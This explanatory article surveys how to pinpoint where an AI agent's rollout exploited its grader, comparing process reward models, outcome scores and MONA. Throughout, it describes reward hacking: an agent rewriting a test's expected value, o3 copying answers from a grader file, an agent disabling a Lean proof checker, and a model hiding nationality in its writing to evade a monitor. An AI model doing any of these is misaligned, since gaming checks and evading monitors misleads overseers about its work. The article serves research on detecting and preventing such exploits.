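# Step-level feedback for locating where a model's rollout exploited its grader

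## What it means to locate an exploit inside a rollout

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its score on a task without doing the work the score was meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, receives a number for the result, and shifts toward whatever earned higher numbers. Language models that write and run code have many opportunities to reward hack because they often work in the same file system as the tests that grade them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) points out that SWE-bench, a well-known collection of coding tasks, puts its test files where the agent can reach them.

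Locating an exploit means identifying which of the model's actions in a run carried it out. The exploit can take up a small part of the run. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 169 runs of agents doing machine-learning research, each containing a hack. They planted the hacks in 128 of these runs. The median run has 264 commands, and the median number of offending commands is one.

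### A run in six steps

In an invented example used throughout, a user reports that a function returns 10 when it should return 12, and a coding agent sets out to fix it.

1. The agent reads the issue.
2. It runs the tests and sees one fail.
3. It edits the function.
4. It runs the tests again and sees the same one fail.
5. It opens the test file and changes the test's expected value from 12 to 10, which is what the function returns.
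6. It runs the tests once more, sees all of them pass, and submits.

The grader runs the test suite, finds no failures and pays 1. The function still returns 10.

The agent here is a *policy*, RL's word for a model seen as a rule that picks the next action, or the next bit of text, from everything that came before. Its attempt from start to finish is a *rollout*, or *trajectory*. Li and colleagues write a trajectory as

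$$\tau = (s_0, r_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, r_T, a_T, o_T),$$

where $s_0$ is the task and the starting environment, and each step adds the agent's private reasoning $r$, a command $a$ and the terminal's output $o$. At step 5, $a$ is the edit to the test file and $r$ is whatever the agent wrote to itself before making it. The *transcript* is the written record of the rollout that a reviewer can read. It may be thinner than the rollout itself, for instance if the developer withholds the reasoning.

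The *grader* is whatever turns the finished rollout into a reward, such as a test suite, a script, an answer checker, or another model acting as judge. In Li and colleagues' setting, it computes $R = V(\text{env}_T)$, a function of the environment's final state. The six-step run gets a reward of 1 because its final state is a repository whose tests pass, and the reward doesn't depend on how the run reached that state.

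An *exploit*, or reward hack, is behavior that raises the grader's score, or is meant to, without doing the task. Step 5 is an example of what Thaman calls tampering, in which the agent alters evaluation code or state and so changes what gets measured. Li and colleagues point out that a reviewer has to read the trajectory to catch hacking, because hacking depends on how the agent obtained the reward, and $R$ is the same whether or not the agent hacked. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports two real runs that received the same reward on a task to work out which telecom records belonged to the same entity. One agent built a matching pipeline from the files it had. The other found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answer labels and reformatted them.

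### Scores, preferences and step-by-step feedback

The 1 that the grader pays is an *outcome reward*: one score for the whole rollout, based on its final result. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent this way, and their recipe shows where the score goes once the run is over. For each task they sample eight rollouts. They subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives a number called the *advantage*. They then apply that one number to every token the model wrote in the rollout. (Their reward also includes a penalty for length, which the arithmetic below ignores.)

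Suppose the six-step run is one of eight, and that it and one other run earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each winning run has an advantage of about 1.7 and each losing run about −0.6. Every step in a run gets the same advantage, so reading the issue at step 1 and falsifying the test at step 5 both get 1.7. Deciding how much of a reward or penalty each step receives is called *credit assignment*. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method used in much of the research on this subject, is based on comparing a rollout with others from the same prompt.

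A *whole-trajectory preference* is a judgment that one complete rollout is better than another. A human or a model might compare the six-step run with one in which the agent left the test alone and repaired the function, and would ideally prefer the second. That preference doesn't show that step 5 made the difference.

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a learned model that scores each step of a rollout given the steps before it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple version. The PRM outputs a probability $q$ that step $z_t$ is correct, given the problem $x$ and the solution so far, and training uses the logarithm as that step's reward:

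$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t}).$$

The policy's penalty is then about 0.1 for a step with a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a step with a probability of 0.1. The six-step run would get six numbers, one per step, instead of one for the whole run.

PRMs come in two kinds, and much of the disagreement about what they can find depends on which kind someone has in mind.

A *correctness PRM* estimates whether a step is valid. Its training labels usually mark the first wrong step, because it can be unclear what correctness means for the steps after it (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026).

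A *value PRM* estimates the probability, after a given step, that the final answer will be correct, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes as $q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t})$. Developers commonly label each step by having a model finish the solution from there many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assigns correctness labels to the solution so far rather than to each step alone. Once a partial solution contains an error, every longer one contains it too, so the first one that the PRM flags identifies the first error. For value labels, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a soft estimate, the share of continuations that succeed, from a hard one, which is 1 if any of them does. If three of eight continuations succeed,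 the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The two kinds can also disagree about the same step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats correctness as a property of the step itself and finds that success counts are noisy labels for it. For example, a mistaken step could get a high count if the model that finishes the solution notices the mistake and repairs it.

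### Onset, exploit step, symptom and failed attempt

People who say they have found "where the hack happened" may mean quite different places in the transcript.

The *exploit step* is the action that carries out the exploit, which is step 5 in the example. The *onset* is the earliest step at which the rollout turned toward the exploit, and it may come earlier. If the agent saw the test fail again at step 4 and then wrote in its reasoning that the quickest way to a passing suite was to change the test, that sentence would be the onset. If the transcript leaves out the reasoning, the edit itself is the earliest visible evidence, so the onset and the exploit step coincide. Datasets define onset differently. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines it as the earliest harmful step.

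Step 6 is the *symptom*. All the tests suddenly pass, which may well catch a reviewer's eye, but an honest run ends with the same command and output. One way to distinguish the symptom from the exploit is to imagine deleting each step in turn. Without the test run at step 6, the agent could still submit and get a reward of 1, but without the edit at step 5, a test would fail during grading and the reward would be 0.

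Real runs have more stages than the example. Zheng and colleagues had annotators mark five positions in each exploit episode: reconnaissance, preparation, first attempt, first successful action, and the point where the outcome came about. They also recorded the first observable condition that made the exploit possible, such as a file that the agent should not have been able to write to. They treated this condition as a visible trigger and did not guess at motive. On a scale where 0 is the start of a run and 1 is the end, the median first attempt comes at 0.60, after legitimate work, and the median first success at 0.76. The medians come from 314 runs with reward hacking, some of which researchers had deliberately elicited, so they may not carry over to ordinary training. They suggest that looking only at the opening or only at the final answer would miss a lot.

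An exploit attempt can also fail. Suppose the grader runs its own copy of the test file instead of the agent's. Kim and colleagues do something close to this by hiding from the agent the failing tests that a correct fix must make pass. The agent makes the same edit at step 5 and sees the same passing result at step 6, but scores 0. Step 5 is still the exploit step of an *attempted* exploit, which would be *successful* only if the grader rewarded it.

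Benchmarks differ on whether a failed attempt counts as reward hacking, as Zheng and colleagues found when they compared source labels. Thaman logs an agent's efforts to crash or stall the grader as exploit attempts even though they earn no credit. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) have a model rate how suspicious each run is from 0 to 1. A run counts as an attempt at 0.3, which includes merely probing for solution files, and as an exploit at 0.85. An exploit counts as successful only if it also received the reward.

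A single run can contain both a failed exploit attempt and a successful one, which makes it hard to name one step as the exploit. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The agent tried to edit a stored build cache but gave up, and that edit never reached the submitted patch. It earned full reward by switching off part of the proof checker from within its own source file. A reviewer who stopped at the cache edit would have found a real attempt but missed the step that produced the reward.

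The transcript may not even show which attempts worked. In roughly half of the episodes whose enabling condition the annotators could not classify, the attempts relied on a workspace feature that never affected grading. The annotators could judge these cases only because the reward records and grader output were still available.

### A position in a run and a point in training

In the literature, "onset" can also mean the point in training when hacking begins. The two uses are easy to confuse because both come with a step number. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a judging model to which they had added a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise, and asked when in training the hacking began.

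Their measure tracks two curves, the average gap between the biased reward and the same judge's reward without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that show the shortcut. Onset is the first training step at which both smoothed curves reach set thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, the researchers try twelve pairs and keep the most frequent onset step. Across the six runs in which hacking took hold, onset ranges from step 68 to step 478.

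A step in that sense is one update of the model's weights, made after sampling a batch of answers, rather than an action by an agent. If a training run of the coding agent had its onset at update 300, test-editing would have become common by about then, and an engineer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The engineer could not tell from the onset where the edit was in any particular transcript, and a stray rollout at update 10 could already contain one. The subject here is the position inside a single rollout, and "step" without qualification means a step of the rollout.

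### What a located step is for

The most direct use is to repair the grader. Step 5 shows that the agent can write to the test file, so someone can remove that permission. Thaman describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model had to extract certain identifiers from a large log. The task should have taken about eight tool calls, but the model used two. It listed the task directory, found a grader's file containing the answers and copied them. The output was correct, so the exploit didn't show up in the outcome score. After Thaman removed the agent's access to that folder, the same agent did the task honestly. Across the benchmark, simple hardening of this sort lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, with no loss in task success.

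Zheng and colleagues warn, however, that banning the particular setting used in the Lean run would leave the underlying problem in place. They argue for controlling which of the agent's files can affect grading at all. In the six-step example, locking one test file would do little good if the agent could edit the test runner's configuration instead.

Locating the exploit also helps assign blame in training. If step 5 is known to be the exploit, the penalty can be applied there and not to the good reading and testing at steps 1 and 2. *My FAULT* (2026) applies step-level penalties, although to ordinary task failures rather than exploits. To check where the penalties land, it uses a separate model to identify the earliest decisive step, the one whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success.

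Locating the exploit also lets a reviewer check a monitor's verdict. A *monitor* is a model or classifier that examines rollouts for exploits, and some monitors return only a verdict on the whole run. The transcripts that Li and colleagues collected have a median length of over a million characters, so a reviewer given only that verdict would have a lot of text to search. Li and colleagues require their monitors to return the numbers of the offending commands. A reviewer can then open command 212, for example, read what comes before and after it, and decide whether the monitor was right.

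Finally, an operator may want to roll the agent back to an earlier state and let it continue from there. Liu and colleagues point to existing work on automated recovery for coding agents and on control layers with built-in rollback. For rollback, the onset can matter more than the exploit step. Restoring the six-step run to the moment just before the edit undoes the damage to the test file, but it may leave the plan to make that edit in the agent's context.

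## The case for judging each step

Outcome scores don't show where a model's reasoning went wrong, and they can miss bad reasoning behind a correct answer. Supporters of step-level feedback argue that having an overseer judge each step gives the model clearer feedback about what to change and reduces its incentive to reach a good result by a bad method. Researchers first tested this on school mathematics, where people can check both the answers and the steps.

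### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two approaches using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. It measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters find at least one wrong step. Trace error therefore counts only mistakes that an answer checker would miss.

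The researchers trained the outcome-based model on sampled solutions that ended in the right number, drawn from many attempts at each problem. They trained the process-based model to imitate solutions that people had written out in full. Final-answer error was nearly the same, at 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the process-based one, but trace error was 19.8% for the outcome-based model and 11.4% for the process-based one. In one of the outcome-based model's solutions, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still gets the correct total of 12 for two days.

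The difference in trace error is less certain than it appears from those two numbers. The outcome-based figure could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the process-based figure from 4.8% to 18.0%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to object to a step. The process-based model was trained on human solutions, without anyone scoring its steps. It also had far more to learn from, since each solution supplied hundreds of tokens and each final answer only one to four.

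The same team did train a PRM, using 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. They sampled 96 answers to each problem from the model trained on human solutions and used the PRM to choose among them. Trace error fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. However, a reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 4.4%. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%, so it had apparently learned to check the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking the steps was easier for it than working out the answer. They caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behavior can raise the score, as when an agent manipulates the users who rate it.

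About six months later, OpenAI researchers found clearer evidence in favor of process feedback by asking a narrower question. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and compared reward models by how well they could pick a good solution from a large set. In this method, called best-of-N selection, the fixed model writes N solutions, the reward model scores them all, and a script checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one.

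Their PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct and scores a solution by multiplying those probabilities, so one low-rated step gives the whole solution a low score. A five-step solution with 0.98 at every step scores about 0.90. If one step drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.09.

Choosing among solutions with the process reward model (PRM) gave the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority vote, which takes the most common answer, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority vote.

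The large PRM and the large outcome model had trained on different data, so comparing them was not a fair test of the two kinds of label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of label. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, even when the outcome labels came from the same large PRM. They attribute this to credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking one more solution as wrong teaches a reward model very little, while identifying the wrong step teaches it a lot. They attribute the earlier tie at DeepMind to the scale of the supervision, because in their own data a small amount of process feedback performed about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

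"Let's Verify Step by Step" also claims that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. The evidence comes only from mathematics, as the paper acknowledges, and only from using the process reward model to select among sampled solutions. The researchers never trained a policy against the reward model, which is when critics expect the policy to game it.

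### Where step labels come from

Much of the later work has sought ways to get step labels without paying for each one. The choice of method matters because what counts as "a good step" depends on where the labels come from.

Human labelers judge each step on its merits. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their labelers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and useful for making progress, neutral if it lacked only progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. Uesato and colleagues instead asked labelers to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. They counted the steps before that mistake as correct and the rest, including the mistake itself, as incorrect.

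The written criteria can also cover more than correctness. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, counts a step as good if the approach was logical, even if it turns out to lead the wrong way. Its criteria also label a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify. That rule might help against exploits, since an agent would gain nothing by making a suspicious command hard to read, but it would also penalize honest work that is hard to verify.

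The cheaper alternative is to label each step by sampling continuations from it. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces this approach to two systems from 2024, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. The share of continuations that reach the accepted answer estimates that particular model's chance of success under that particular grader. In the six-step coding run, nearly every continuation sampled after the test edit would pass the tests, so the edit would get a label close to 1. A value PRM trained on such labels inherits the grader's flaw.

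Agent research still relies heavily on this kind of estimate. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that an agent's individual actions are often not clearly correct or incorrect, which pushes researchers toward estimating their correctness from the eventual outcome.

The third source is a judging model. It can be a PRM already trained on human labels, like the large one in the OpenAI experiment, or a general language model told to criticize each step. In GenPRM, a 2025 system that *PRO-Step* builds on, the judge writes out its reasons before giving a label, so a reviewer can read them. A passing label means that this model, with these instructions, rated the step acceptable. Where the domain allows it, some researchers now get the training labels from formal verification tools instead. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* goes further and replaces the learned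 judge with programmed checks on each step, on the grounds that a PRM brings back the gaming that automatic answer checking was supposed to prevent.

### Finding the first error

Selecting a good solution is an indirect test of whether a PRM can find a bad step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests this more directly. The team collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark the earliest step that contains an error. The model under test must return the number of that step, or −1 if it finds no error.

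The benchmark stops at the first error, as correctness labels usually do. If a solver gets $x = 2$ where the right value is $x = 3$ and then does flawless algebra with 2, people can reasonably disagree about whether the algebra is correct. The first error can also be hard to identify. The team kept a solution only if at least three annotators with doctoral-level training agreed on it, and discarded about 30% because five annotators could not produce three matching answers. On the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions the team kept.

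To score a model, ProcessBench takes its accuracy $a$ on solutions with an error and its accuracy $b$ on solutions without one, and combines them as a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that approves everything has $b = 100\%$ but $a = 0$, so it scores 0. A model that gets 30% of the flawed solutions and 90% of the sound ones right scores 45%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. A model gets no credit for naming a step that is only near the error.

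Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These figures support step-level feedback more than any model's score does. On the hardest problems, an answer checker would have given all of these solutions full reward, though about half were flawed. The errors are ordinary mistakes rather than exploits, but they show how much an outcome score can miss.

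The same annotations give reason to doubt labels made from sampled continuations, since they show how often a right answer follows a wrong step. The results fit this, as the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on such labels, averaged an F1 of 31.5, while a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained for ProcessBench on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 56.5. General language models prompted to look for the first error could do better still, with OpenAI's o1-mini at 87.9. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly useful for comparing methods.

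Human-style labels still seem to matter for this task. In a September 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that a process reward model with additional large-scale step supervision had the best overall result on ProcessBench, and that one trained on pseudo-labels (automatic guesses at the step labels) had a very low F1.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a way to do without both step labels and answers. The method places a plus sign after each step that it supposes to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then reads off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. The score for an error at step $j$ is

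$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. The score for "no error" adds up the plus terms for all the steps. Suppose that a three-step solution has plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The scores for an error at steps 1, 2 and 3 are about −2.3, −0.5 and −2.2, and the score for no error is about −1.8, so the method picks step 2. The researchers score several solutions together, which gives the language model more to compare, and train a PRM to reproduce the results. On ProcessBench, this improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points over using the same language model to judge each solution separately. The resulting PRM can still only be as good as the language model's sense of what a wrong step looks like.

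### Judging the actions of agents

An agent's steps are harder to judge than lines of algebra. A search that finds nothing may have been sensible to try, and a command that looks harmless may break a rule from ten steps earlier. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge such steps. It contains 1,000 trajectories from agents that answer questions using search, call software functions, and handle customer-service conversations. Five models produced the trajectories on 200 tasks, and human experts labeled all 8,509 of the agents' steps.

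A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The 0 label lets agents explore without penalty. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Under this rule, the test edit at step 5 of the coding run and the test run at step 6 that relies on it would both get −1.

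Two experts labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. The experts had seen labels suggested by three language models, which could have pushed them toward the same answers. To check for this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without suggestions, and those labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps.

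They then tested 20 language models as judges. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, not far below the 84% that fresh human labelers achieved on the smaller sample. But it correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs, including runs where the correct answer was that there was no error. The best openly available model scored 68.5% on steps and 52.0% on first errors. First-error accuracy is the more relevant measure for locating an exploit, since a judge can label most steps correctly and still miss the step where the run first went wrong.

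Part of the difficulty is telling a neutral step from a wrong one. Judges leaned toward +1 and did worst on neutral steps, which they most often called correct. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. In the coding run, the agent's first edit to the function, at step 3, doesn't fix the bug. A judge could fairly call that edit a reasonable attempt or an error. If the judge calls it an error, step 3 becomes the first error in the run, and the tampering at step 5 is just one of the later bad steps.

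Even imperfect step judgments can improve on outcome judgments alone. On GAIA, a set of research tasks for agents, the researchers had models choose one of eight runs per task. Picking the first run that DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking predicted would succeed gave 56.6% accuracy. Using its step labels to choose among the runs it predicted would succeed raised accuracy to 64.2%. Accuracy rose less for Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning, from 56.6% to 58.5%. A perfect chooser would have reached 77.4%.

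### Approving a step without waiting for its result

Uesato and colleagues gave an early version of another argument for step-level feedback, one that doesn't depend on catching the bad step. An agent rewarded for total user satisfaction can gain by nudging users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in their tastes adds nothing to the reward for the earlier action that caused it, so training does not encourage that action.

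Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its target is the multi-step exploit, in which at least two steps are needed to get the reward and neither would be enough alone. Ordinary RL encourages such plans because it chooses an action $a$ in state $s_i$ for its immediate reward plus everything expected to follow:

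$$\max_a \; r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

$$\max_a \; r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer looks ahead, which is why the approval is "non-myopic", but must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

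Suppose an overseer gives the test edit in the coding run a score of −0.5, and the submission at step 6 earns 1. Under ordinary RL with no discounting, the edit is worth −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, more than the 0 earned by leaving the test alone, so the agent learns to make the edit despite the overseer's disapproval. Under MONA, the 1 counts only toward step 6, so the edit is worth −0.5.

This is why step-level scores alone may not be enough. In all three of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RL led to multi-step exploits even though it received the same step-level feedback as MONA.

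In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its score on a separate set of good tests was low. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the score on the separate tests was higher. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, and they believe this affected what it tried during training.

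That exploit would be hard for any step-level judge to locate. Each test is correct, and the code passes them. A reviewer checking the run for a bad step might well find nothing to object to until the code, even though the setup for the exploit came earlier.

In the second experiment, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. In one pair of applications that were identical apart from nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers swapped nationalities, the ordinary RL model's performance dropped sharply,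 while the MONA model's didn't change. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RL can produce hidden signals between steps, but weak evidence that the monitor's penalty caused them.

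The third experiment uses a grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The exploit came back because the agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy instead. Labels from sampled continuations work in much the same way, and the researchers rule them out for this reason. An overseer who wants MONA's guarantee about incentives therefore can't use these labels, even though they are the easiest step labels to get.

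MONA will also almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary RL. It would struggle to find something like AlphaGo's Move 37, a winning Go move that experts at first took for a blunder, because an overseer who can't see the point of such a move won't approve it. In theory, if the approval for each action equals the return an expert would be expected to get by taking over afterward, MONA picks the action with the highest such return at each step and does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues still don't recommend MONA for current systems. They would try better monitoring first, and they see MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people can't follow.

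The main objection is that the overseer has to understand the step. MONA does not address exploits that fit inside a single action, such as code that hard-codes the expected test outputs, or the test edit in the coding run. If the overseer had mistaken that edit for a legitimate correction, training would have reinforced it. The agent also still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer.

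Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step exploits are often easier to detect, and that developers should make steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They admit that nobody knows how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system. Giving the overseer more capable help can also bring the problem back. If a prediction market supplied the approvals in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid the action up without telling anyone why, so the overseer would approve the exploit without understanding it.

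## The case for outcome scores and whole-trajectory preferences

An overseer who scores every step has to understand every step, which takes skilled people or a strong model. Checking the final result takes neither, because a program can run the tests or compare the answer with a known one at almost no cost. Persuasive reasoning does not affect the score. Supporters of outcome scores add that the results of enough rollouts may contain all the information needed to train a policy. Whole-trajectory preferences extend the approach to tasks with no answer to check, since a judge can often tell which of two attempts is better without saying why.

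Neither signal identifies a particular step, so researchers have looked for ways to trace a whole rollout's label back to individual steps.

### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

In early 2025, DeepSeek decided against PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using only rewards from fixed rules. A program compared the model's answer to a math problem with the known answer, or ran its code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. During training, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody scored the individual steps of its reasoning.

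The researchers say they avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack such models in large-scale RL, and because retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. They had also tried a PRM early in the project and given it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes their explanation that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

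The researchers also skipped the usual stage of training on example solutions before RL, because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. Scoring steps by human standards could limit exploration in a similar way, as it does in MONA.

DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding PRMs come from one team's abandoned attempt, which is weak evidence that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking. The objection about hacking also applies to learned outcome models, which DeepSeek ruled out for reasoning tasks as well. For general requests, where no rule could check the answer, the company trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model choosing the better one in each pair. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward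 hacking. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports fixed checks over learned ones more strongly than it supports outcome scores over step scores.

Other researchers have also used outcome checks to catch a PRM that was going wrong. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the score from a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts kept rising during training, while the agent's actual success rate peaked and then fell. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes similar hacking and adds a reward based on known correct answers to counter it.

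A fixed check also takes much less work than step labels. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that collecting step labels by sampling continuations takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. With eight continuations from each step, a ten-step solution requires 80 extra rollouts, whereas an outcome label requires only a check of the original answer.

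All of this depends on the check being sound and the agent being unable to interfere with it. In the six-step coding run, the test suite is a fixed program, so clever wording can't change its result, but the suite reads its expected value from a file the agent can edit.

### Whether outcome scores contain enough information

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single outcome score for a long rollout is nearly as good to learn from as a score for every step. Learning from outcome scores may take more data, but the extra amount grows only polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially.

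In their setting, every step has a true reward $r^\star(s_h, a_h)$ that depends on the current state and the action. Step-level data lists all of these rewards. Outcome data gives only their total, $R$. The learner starts with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose totals best match the recorded ones:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2.$$

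It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of rollouts, and hands that batch to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. For any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in its predicted total reward satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the total that $\hat r$ predicts. $H$ is the number of steps, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of recorded rollouts. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the bound. The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor.

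$C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures how well the recorded rollouts cover what $\pi$ does. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the recorded rollouts do. Suppose a task has 20 steps with only one possible state at each, and the recorded rollouts choose the right action half the time while $\pi$ always does. Then $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2, but $\pi$'s complete trajectory is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely under $\pi$ as in the recorded data. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough, even though an outcome score covers a complete trajectory.

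Errors in $\hat r$ can cancel. If it is too high by 0.5 at one step and too low by 0.5 at another, the total is still right. The proof handles this problem using the Markov property, under which what happens after a state depends on that state and not on how the rollout reached it. If many recorded rollouts pass through the same state, each way of reaching it appears with many different continuations. An error that depended on how the rollout reached the state could not cancel against all of those continuations, so some totals would be wrong.

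The theorem requires the true reward function to be among the candidates and each recorded outcome to be the sum of the true step rewards. The rollouts must be independent samples from a single policy, collected in advance, and must cover the behavior of the policy that the learner ends up with. DeepSeek used GRPO to train on newly generated rollouts, a setting that Jia and colleagues leave for later work.

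The Markov assumption is a problem for language models because a model's state is usually everything in its context, so two different histories never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ then essentially becomes the much larger ratio for complete trajectories. Outcome data may still be nearly as good as step data, because guarantees for step data also depend on coverage, but both could require an impractical number of rollouts.

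They prove a similar result for whole-trajectory preferences, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible totals. That factor comes from the standard model of preferences. In that model, when one rollout is far better than another, nearly every comparison favors the better one, so the learner finds out little about how much better it is.

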